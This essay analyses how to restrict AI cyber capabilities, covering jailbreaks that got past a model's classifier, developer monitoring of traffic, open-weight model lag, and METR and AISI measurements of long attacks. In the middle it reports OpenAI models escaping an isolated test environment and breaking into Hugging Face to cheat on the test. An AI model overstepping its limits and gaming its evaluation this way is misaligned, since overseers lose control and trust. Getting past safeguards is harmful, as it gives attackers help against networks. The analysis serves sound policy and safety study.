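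The episode supports the skill view in one respect. Fable 5's ability to plan, write programs and work for days had been public since the launch, and Anthropic did not suggest in its account that any of this prompted the order. The government acted when it heard that the safeguards had failed to block a cyber skill. It showed a similar concern over GPT-5.6. Cyber Security News reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had asked for a restricted launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI accepted this for the time being but objected to it as a long-term arrangement because it kept the best tools from customers, including defenders.

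In both cases, however, the government restricted the whole model because of a concern about one skill. A company that used Fable 5 for accounting lost access along with everyone else, although nobody had raised concerns about that use. The bottleneck argument is meant to avoid such broad restrictions.

Anthropic also disputes that the escaped skill was scarce. It found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an exploit, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If this is right, Fable 5 gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get from other models, and the order was a false alarm by the standard of the bottleneck argument. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Still, comparing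 Fable 5 with other available models was the right test, though there had been little time to run it three days after the launch.

The misunderstanding, if it was one, arose partly from how the safeguards work. A classifier cannot detect a user's purpose, so Anthropic blocks many requests that are probably harmless. This creates a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier gets help only with routine security work and would have to get much further past it for help with dangerous work. Anthropic says the Amazon finding falls within this margin. But to outsiders, any answer that the safeguards should have blocked looks like a failure, and the government had no agreed scale for judging how serious this one was.

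Anthropic has since begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task it opens up, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could learn it. The first criterion applies the bottleneck argument to safeguards. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on that criterion, and a government using the scale could have asked for a repair without shutting anything down.

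### When a safeguard fails

Blocking a skill does not remove it from the model. Fable 5 has all the skills of Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that worked across all harmful cyber tasks would give the public something close to the restricted model, including its planning and programming skills. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had yet found such a "universal jailbreak" for Fable 5, but that making any model completely resistant was probably impossible.

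The combination of capabilities determines how bad a safeguard failure would be. If safeguards failed on a model that could write an exploit but not use it, the attacker would still have to do the rest of the work, whereas Fable 5 could carry out much of the attack itself. Testing for a single skill may therefore identify what to block without indicating how strong the safeguards need to be.

Persistence can also help an attacker get past safeguards, since a technique that rarely works may eventually work if repeated. Anthropic has tested for this with an automated attacker that could keep trying for 400 turns. Fable 5 resisted it better than the company's earlier public models, and by launch Anthropic had seen no successful attacks on complex, realistic tasks.

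The developer has an advantage because failed attempts leave a record. Anthropic keeps all traffic from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests, and it can close an account before an attempt succeeds. It also says that when the Amazon technique gets past the new classifier, the answer may be too vague to help an attacker. Monitoring may become harder as models change. Campus Technology reported that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks substantially better than its predecessor, but that its written reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

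Supporters of judging by skill can reply that a developer can repair a safeguard quickly. In the 18 days between the export-control order and its withdrawal, Anthropic trained a better classifier without rebuilding the model. Nobody could remove long-horizon planning from a work assistant in that time, and nobody would want to. Anthropic has also promised to monitor the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock and to respond to the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms them.

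This is a good reply as long as the weakness is first found by people who will report it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's partners, and its researchers' finding reached people who could act on it, whereas a criminal would have kept it secret. Fable 5 was also off the market while Anthropic worked on the repair, so no customer could exploit the weakness. If the model had stayed on sale with a more serious flaw in its safeguards, 18 days would have been a long time, because Anthropic's own engineers got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight.

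Repairs also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. Looking for a security flaw and looking for an ordinary mistake both involve reading code closely for errors, so a stricter block on the first will also stop some of the second. According to the bottleneck argument, safeguards can leave the useful abilities alone, but this is hardest to do in programming, the work for which these models are most useful.

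## The case for controlling tools, users and defences instead of models

Some researchers think no safeguard inside a model can reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones. They would rather control what an agent can reach, check who is using it, and strengthen the systems it might attack.

### What a model cannot see

The best-known statement of this view is *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening something harmful. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the attachment or linked web page, which the attacker never has to show the model. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write legitimate emails too, including honest marketing.

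Narayanan and Kapoor find the same problem in disinformation. A propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite social media research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A model that writes only accurate text could therefore still help to produce the more damaging kind of content.

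Some proponents of this approach conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit where attackers use a model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses can stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They accept a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce whatever the user's purpose. They also want testers to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing models and other technologies.

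*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply posted under the name Cullen in May 2024, argues that the claim is too broad. Some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, it argues, and blanket statements that exclude either are unhelpful. This is sensible, but we still need to know which measures belong where.

Long-horizon planning weakens the context argument, because a model that carries out more of an attack has more information about it. The argument is strongest when the model supplies only a small fragment, which can look entirely innocent. Someone who wants a phishing email, for example, can simply ask for an email about a deadline. An agent that carries out most of an attack explores the network, handles the stolen passwords and sorts the stolen data. GTG-1002 had to deceive Claude about the purpose of this work.

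A security tester hired by a network's owner asks a model for many of the same steps as an attacker would, and the model has no way to check the tester's contract. Identity checks can distinguish the two better than refusals can, which is an argument for controlling users.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a company hosting a model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request on its own. Anthropic eventually detected GTG-1002 because of its sustained activity. But this works only when people use the model through a company's servers, because anyone can run a model unobserved once its developer publishes the weights. A policy of watching users therefore depends on at least one restriction on the model itself, which is keeping its weights unpublished.

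In 2024 the essay rated the marginal risk of open models in finding software vulnerabilities as low. It also suggested that testers should give early warning if AI became able to automate a complex cyberattack, from researching the victim to hiding the traces. By September 2025, Claude was doing most of the hands-on work in such a campaign. Marginal risk is still the right thing to measure, but the essay's low rating no longer holds for cyberattacks.

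### The missing rungs of the ladder

Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, illustrates the context argument by describing misuse in terms of ladders and gates in the center's August 2026 blog post *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is the expertise, money, materials, staff and access that the actor can use to reach it. A state or an expert already has much of the ladder, while a novice has very little.

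A model can provide some of what a person or group lacks to cause harm, for example by explaining a method, writing code or working out why an attempt failed. The danger depends on what they still lack afterwards. A model can explain uranium enrichment to anyone, but it cannot supply centrifuges. An ordinary person would still be unable to enrich uranium, but the explanation might fill one of the last gaps for a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

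Musheno's evidence from biology shows how a model can help people with one step but not the next. In one study, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed hands-on work with several stages.

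This resembles the bottleneck argument for judging one dangerous skill, but the ladder includes the attacker in the measurement. Testing a model alone cannot show how dangerous it is. Musheno wants testers to compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a given model. Such tests would be slow and expensive, and a developer who sells to the public would still have to plan for whichever customer is closest to being able to cause serious harm.

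The ladder also draws attention to barriers outside the model, such as companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA. These barriers need upkeep, and Musheno notes that the US government's updated framework for screening such orders, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. Anyone who prefers screening to restricting a model should count only the screening already in place.

In a cyberattack, a model may supply most of what the attacker needs. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range built to resemble a well-defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, given only an objective and a connection to the network, took control of the target systems in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI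 had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. Real attackers would often face harder conditions. Still, someone with access to such a model would need little else to attack a network like this one.

The ladder is therefore a good reason to concentrate on materials and facilities in nuclear proliferation and, so far, in biology. It is a much weaker reason to leave cyber-capable models unrestricted. Musheno instead recommends safeguards aimed at whichever barrier AI is weakening, including restricted access to highly capable cyber models.

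He also recounts an incident that should worry anyone who would rely on limiting an agent's tools. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped an environment meant to be isolated and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information that would help them cheat on the test. This loss of control involved no malicious user, but it bears on misuse too, because if OpenAI could not confine its own agents, a typical customer may struggle to do so. In a statement on such incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that detecting trouble afterwards would not be enough and that strong safeguards had to be in place from the outset.

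### What small models could do with the right code

Another reason to look beyond the model is that much of a system's capability may come from the software around the model. In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Stanislav Fort tried to show this in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, using software flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise the model. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells a system for finding and repairing such flaws. The system can use models from many developers, so AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model.

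Fort's team gave eight models the flawed piece of code from FreeBSD, an operating system, and asked them to assess it. The team also gave them some background about what the code did. The models had one attempt and no tools, so they could not run the code or look at the rest of the program. All eight recognised the flaw. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens, less than a hundredth of Mythos Preview's price.

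The models' results differed widely on a subtler flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked out the whole problem. Kimi K2, another open-weight model, worked out part of it. One model that had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

The ranking changed again on a simple exercise in which the code looked dangerous but was safe. GPT-OSS-120b got it wrong, as did many larger and more expensive models, while the smaller GPT-OSS model got it right. Fort calls this pattern "jagged" and argues that no single model is best at security work. He concludes that the lasting advantage comes from the system that chooses where to look, checks the findings and gets repairs accepted.

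Critics replied that AISLE had already done the hard part. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared searching a million lines of code to finding a needle in a haystack, and AISLE's test to telling a needle from a single straw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* similarly objected that the small models matched Mythos Preview only when given very detailed context. Fort acknowledges that some prompts contained hints, and he describes the results as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

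False alarms are a more serious problem. After a reader pointed out that one model still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, AISLE had six models each examine that code three times. Of the 18 answers, 12 wrongly called it vulnerable, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. At that rate, a scan of 10,000 sound pieces of code would produce more than 6,600 false alarms. The rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, because repaired code closely resembles the flawed original, but somebody would still have to separate the real flaws from the false alarms.

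Code execution can do much of that sorting, but AISLE left it out of its test, so the results are weak evidence about models that can run code. A small model with tools might do better than the test suggests, and one that had to choose the code itself would do worse.

Building a working attack was also harder than recognising the flaw. The small models reasoned well about whether an attacker could use the FreeBSD flaw, but none found the method Mythos Preview used to overcome a practical obstacle. Several proposed other methods, which nobody tested. Fort agrees that Mythos-class models are distinctive here, though he expects the gap to narrow once other models have tools. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that AISLE's study and a second one both left open the possibility that Mythos is better at building exploits.

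Results from Anthropic and AISI suggest that the advantage is real. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview wrote far more exploits than Opus 4.6. On Zero Energy, changing the model turned consistent failure into success in every completed run. A better scaffold might have helped the weaker models, but the choice of model clearly mattered a great deal.

AISLE has stronger evidence than this test that the system matters. It says its system has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders confirmed, including all 12 fixed in one security release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In a reply to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort asked readers not to confuse these discoveries with the "toy experiments" on small models. The system found these flaws in real programs, without anyone picking out the relevant code for it. AISLE used Anthropic's models among others, but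 says they did not consistently do better than the rest.

Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that other security companies have built systems that use a mix of models. People can therefore divide work among several models, none of which has the whole combination of abilities. This is a bigger problem for restricting models by their abilities than the results on isolated code are, because a rule applied to one model at a time could miss what the whole system can do.

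### How long a restriction lasts

Restricting a model also achieves less if anyone can soon download one nearly as good. Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026) that open-weight models had made it pointless to debate who should get Mythos.

The most careful measurement of how far open-weight models lag closed ones is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

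The low and high ends of the July range come from different kinds of test. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the strongest open-weight model AISI had tested. On 70 security tasks, each testing a particular skill, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On cyber ranges, where a model has to carry an attack through many connected steps, it matched only Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed by five months on the individual tasks and by more than seven on the main cyber range.

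This suggests that open-weight models are further behind in sustaining an attack than in the individual skills it needs. A government that watched only the skills might think that dangerous open-weight models were closer than they are. But AISI treats the comparison as weak evidence, because it used only a few ranges. AISI also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a security skill or lost track of the task.

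Open-weight models were cheaper too. A run of 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could buy about 70 runs with V4-Pro. The extra runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds.

The lag AISI found between closed and open-weight models may not hold for the most recent closed models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances, and AISI says its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat them. If they did so at the same pace, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027.

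Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote in December that open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's would likely become available during 2027, Help Net Security reported. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had jointly warned that AI models capable of serious attacks were months away from broad availability. The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* called such a public warning extremely unusual.

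Most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models, according to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, published in September by the British defence think tank RUSI. This may be partly because Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their own customers, while nobody can monitor a criminal who runs GLM-5.2 on a private machine.

### Using the delay to repair software

The companies that restrict their models agree that the abilities will spread. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan*, from April 2026, said that AI with advanced cyber abilities would "almost certainly" become available worldwide. The companies' main reply is that a delay of a few months helps if defenders use it to repair software.

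In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called this period a "defender's window", in which rapid advances in AI give defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. It proposed that governments require developers, the companies that host models, the businesses that deploy them and users to secure the systems they control. Anthropic gave the same justification for Project Glasswing. AISI likewise describes the time it takes open-weight models to catch up as time to prepare.

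Good evidence, including the fixes to OpenBSD, Linux and Firefox, shows that AI helps people repair software. OpenAI's Codex Security, which checks code and proposes repairs, had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws by April, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reported that two British government pilots had used leading models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems.

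It is less clear how much these repairs depended on any restriction. Codex Security began as a private test in late 2025, before OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. To credit a restriction with the repairs, we would need to know how many flaws attackers would have exploited before they were fixed if everyone had received the model at the same time, and none of the counts measures that.

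They also leave out how many flaws remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 50 serious flaws and that an attacker with a strong model has a 10% chance of finding each one. The attacker then has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If defenders repair half the flaws, the chance is still 93%, and if they repair nine in ten, it falls to 41%. On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the last repairs, and a window for repairs that closes when only half the flaws are fixed achieves little.

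The real outlook may be better, because defenders and attackers who use similar models tend to find the same flaws, as the copies of Mythos Preview did in Firefox. If defenders search first, they will probably repair the flaws that an attacker's model would find most easily. This advantage depends on defenders having a model at least as good as the one attackers will have later, which is a reason to give defenders a head start.

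A repair protects only the organisations that install it, and it can put the others at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), a strategy paper by Estonian officials and security specialists, reports that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack has shrunk from months to days, and sometimes to hours. The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. A hospital that takes weeks to install repairs may be in more danger after a wave of them is released than before.

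The Estonian paper therefore recommends deciding in advance which services must not fail and limiting what an attacker gains from a successful break-in, rather than trying to make systems invulnerable. These measures help against any attacker, including one who uses an open-weight model that no developer can withdraw.

Much of the necessary work is also familiar. Haigh's advice includes taking unnecessary systems off the internet, protecting administrators' accounts and keeping tested backups. Infosecurity Magazine reported him as saying that the tools and standards needed to protect Britain already existed, and that the urgency was new. In *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*, Murray compared buying AI defences before doing the basics to using a robot guard dog to defend an unlocked door.

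This is good advice, but a weak argument for relying on defences alone, because organisations have had years to follow most of it and many have not. Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks without human help. Until that changes, restricting models and improving defences complement each other, because restriction gives organisations time that is useful only if they improve their defences.

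### Defenders outside the programmes

Giving some defenders a head start leaves others at a disadvantage. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security workers were facing high refusal rates across the leading models in August. Attackers, meanwhile, have alternatives to these models. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that in April Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued for wider access, saying malicious groups could do real harm with "capable mid-tier systems".

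Small organisations such as hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the staff to operate a powerful cyber model even if a developer offers them one, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. OpenAI planned to reach them through managed security providers, companies that look after other organisations' systems. This lets more organisations benefit but makes the providers responsible for much of the oversight. Small organisations also need protection, since at least one in five cyber incidents in 2025 hit a company with fewer than 1,000 employees, Axios reported. In May 2025 the NCSC warned of a growing divide between organisations that could keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that could not.

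Both companies have tried to reduce this burden. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits through its *Daybreak* programme. Anthropic also began working with security companies in August to build Mythos 5 into their products. If a product delivers repairs, a small utility can benefit without passing a developer's checks itself.

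Credits do not help researchers who are denied access by a developer, and the case for denying it weakens over time. When a model is new, withholding its cyber skills may deny attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. Once an open-weight model has the same skills, attackers can download it, and the restriction mainly burdens people who follow the rules. If the NCSC is right, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra's skills during 2027.

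## How much long-horizon planning adds

AISI found that open-weight models lag further behind on whole attacks than on single security skills. The evidence was weak, but the result fits a wider pattern in which a model can fail at a whole job even when it can do every part.

### How long tasks go wrong

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its accounts to new software. An agent that plans badly may lose track of the goal and spend its time tidying one spreadsheet. It may forget what it has tried and repeat a repair that already failed. It may also build on its own errors. If it misreads the currency in one file, every total that depends on that file will be wrong, even if its arithmetic is correct.

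AI agents in early 2025 often seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives an example from biology. Agents could search online databases and find the right DNA sequences for a plasmid, a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. But they struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they put the sequences in the wrong order.

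The step model from the combination argument shows how much reliability a long task demands. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.5 and solving for n gives the number of steps that the model completes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

A model that is 99% reliable at each step can complete 69 steps half the time, and one that is 99.9% reliable can complete 693. When the reliability per step, p, is close to 1, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task it can handle. These two models would score less than one percentage point apart on a test of single steps, although one can handle tasks ten times as long.

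### An experiment with a very simple task

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derived the same formula and then tested whether real models follow it. They gave each model a list in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 12 and "chair" for −5, the total after those two words would be 7. The researchers supplied the knowledge (the list) and the plan (which word to look up next), so a model could fail only at carrying out the plan.

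They tested two open-weight families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, in sizes from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first step right every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. By the formula, that corresponds to a reliability of about 95% per turn, compared with 100% on the first step. Larger models lasted longer, even though most of the smaller ones had also done the first step perfectly.

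The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, which the formula does not allow for. The cause could have been the growing length of the conversation record or the growing number of mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, but even their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Besides affecting the total, a mistake therefore made further mistakes more likely.

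The Qwen3 models did not show this effect when they reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training had rewarded success at the task over continuing the text plausibly, or because the models considered each turn afresh, since their earlier reasoning was no longer in the record.

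Reasoning also let models do more steps in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably chain two steps. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed about 200, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed more than 1,000. Reasoning uses tokens, so part of what looks like better planning comes from spending more computing on each answer.

Long-horizon planning includes revising a plan, but the experiment measures only how well a model keeps to one, and it counts a run as failed even if the model later corrects itself. It also used 2025 models and one repeated action, while a real agent chooses among many. The later tests by METR, OpenAI and AISI measure success on whole tasks, so they show that newer models get much further but not whether old errors still mislead them. This effect is probably weaker in models that reason before acting. But Claude sometimes gave GTG-1002's operators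 false results, and an agent that trusts a false entry in its own notes will go wrong even if it reasons well from there.

Deleting the record helped the models in the experiment because they needed only the current total from it. But an agent trying to repair a program or break into a network needs to remember which approaches have failed.

### How METR measures the time horizon

The time horizon expresses task length in human working time, since real tasks are not divided into equal steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the measure, estimated that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

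METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it uses the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve has the form

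P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, and agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

A long task in METR's sense is like repairing a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could work on them side by side. The same distinction applies to attacks. A group can divide the search for flaws in a large program among many copies of a model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos Preview. Taking over a network is harder to divide, because each step depends on what the previous ones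 uncovered. Long-horizon planning therefore probably adds less to finding flaws than to using them.

METR's time horizon measures more than planning. METR gives the agent a scaffold with tools, lets it work through many steps up to a limit on tokens and time, and checks whether the token limit was high enough. A longer horizon can therefore come from better planning, better use of code execution, or more useful work per token.

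### The latest readings

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reported that Mythos Preview then reached the edge of what METR could measure, at roughly 16 hours.

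METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using then. Measuring a model's time horizon requires tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't. Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few that could set an upper limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and more often has to guess how long people would take to do them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model was clearly better than its predecessors, but METR could not tell whether it was slightly or enormously better.

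METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in an update that added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relayed a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Because the account is second-hand and the figure is hard to measure, "about a week" is best read as an order of magnitude.

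METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts, however, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

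### What a success rate of one half leaves out

A company would rarely hand work to an agent that fails half the time, so METR also publishes a horizon for 80% success, which is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview.

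If every step were equally likely to fail, the 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 is 3.1. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 5.5 times the 80% horizon, likely because some tasks are hard for a model for reasons largely unrelated to their length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Better planning will not enable a model to complete a task that requires knowledge it lacks.

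An attacker who loses little by failing may accept a much lower success rate than a company would. By the step formula, a model succeeds one time in ten at tasks 3.3 times as long as its 50% horizon. Published horizons can therefore understate how long a task a patient attacker could attempt, at least where failure has no consequences.

Benchmark horizons may also overstate what models do outside tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents succeeded at real tasks inside the company. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite this fast progress, the October rates are far below what a model with a 50% horizon of a working week ought to achieve. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16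 minutes, even after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. His figure for Google is about 9 minutes. He concludes that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work.

For research inside an AI company, he is probably right. METR says that its human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, and that an expert who knows the project would often be faster. Its tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can check. But someone attacking a company is usually new to its network, and many steps of an attack have clear results, since a stolen password either works or it doesn't. METR's figures may therefore apply better to cyberattacks than to most office work.

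The biggest difference between METR's tasks and a real attack is how much mistakes matter. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that, by METR's own account, very few of the tasks penalize mistakes. An attacker on a defended network can face severe consequences for a mistake.

### A 32-step attack

AISI's cyber tests give more direct evidence about attacks. In early 2023, the best models could complete cyber tasks that would take an expert less than ten minutes. By mid-2025, they could complete tasks that would take an expert over an hour. AISI then estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, models would have taken about three more years to reach 20-hour tasks.

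AISI's cyber range The Last Ones is such a task. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer version did so in 6 of 10.

By the step formula, a small change in a model's reliability may be enough to produce such results. To finish 32 equally hard steps in 3 of 10 attempts, a model must succeed at each step 96.3% of the time. To finish in 6 of 10, it needs 98.4%, a difference that would be hard to notice on a single step. The improvement could also be due to chance, because ten attempts are very few. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do this much better nearly one time in five.

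It is hard to tell from these results how much of the improvement was in planning. Opus 4.6 may have averaged 16 steps because it was likely to slip at any point, in which case it should occasionally have finished. Or it may have kept reaching one step that it didn't know how to do. AISI had the same difficulty when it compared open-weight models. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving a stalled model the answer to the step it was stuck on. If the model then finished the attack, it had lacked a skill, but if it soon went wrong again, its planning was probably at fault.

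The Last Ones also lacked much of what makes a real attack difficult. It had no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that real networks often have, and it didn't penalise models for actions that would have set off an alarm. On a monitored network, a longer attack gives defenders more chances to notice it. If each step has a 2% chance of alerting someone, a 32-step attack goes unnoticed about half the time and a 200-step attack less than 2% of the time. The ability to keep going for hundreds of steps therefore helps most against organisations that don't monitor their networks, and AISI's results are best read as evidence about attacks on those organisations. GPT-6 Astra's later success on the harder Zero Energy range has the same limit.

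### Whether people can supply the plan

A strong objection to counting long-horizon planning as a danger in its own right is that human attackers can already plan. A competent group knows what it wants from a network and what steps to take, in what order, to get it. It can give a model one short task at a time, check the result and decide what comes next. On this view, a model that plans for itself saves the group some work but doesn't let it do anything new.

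The GTG-1002 campaign partly supports this, since people made the main decisions and their scaffold did some of the planning. A scaffold is also a plan that has to be written only once, so one skilled person could write it and share it with others who could not have written it themselves.

But a written plan is weakest when something unexpected happens, because its writer can't foresee every failure. Then either the model must revise the plan or an expert must step in. Some evidence suggests that models now depend less on their scaffolds. AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on a software engineering test by almost 40% compared with a basic one, and that this advantage later appeared to shrink. AISI could not tell whether the models had caught up or the test had become too easy.

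The more reliable the model is, the less often an expert has to step in. Suppose an attack has 200 steps, the model succeeds at each with probability p, and an expert fixes every failure. The expert then steps in 200 × (1 − p) times on average. The table uses invented numbers to show this average and the chance that the model finishes without help.

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Average number of times an expert steps in | Chance of finishing without an expert |
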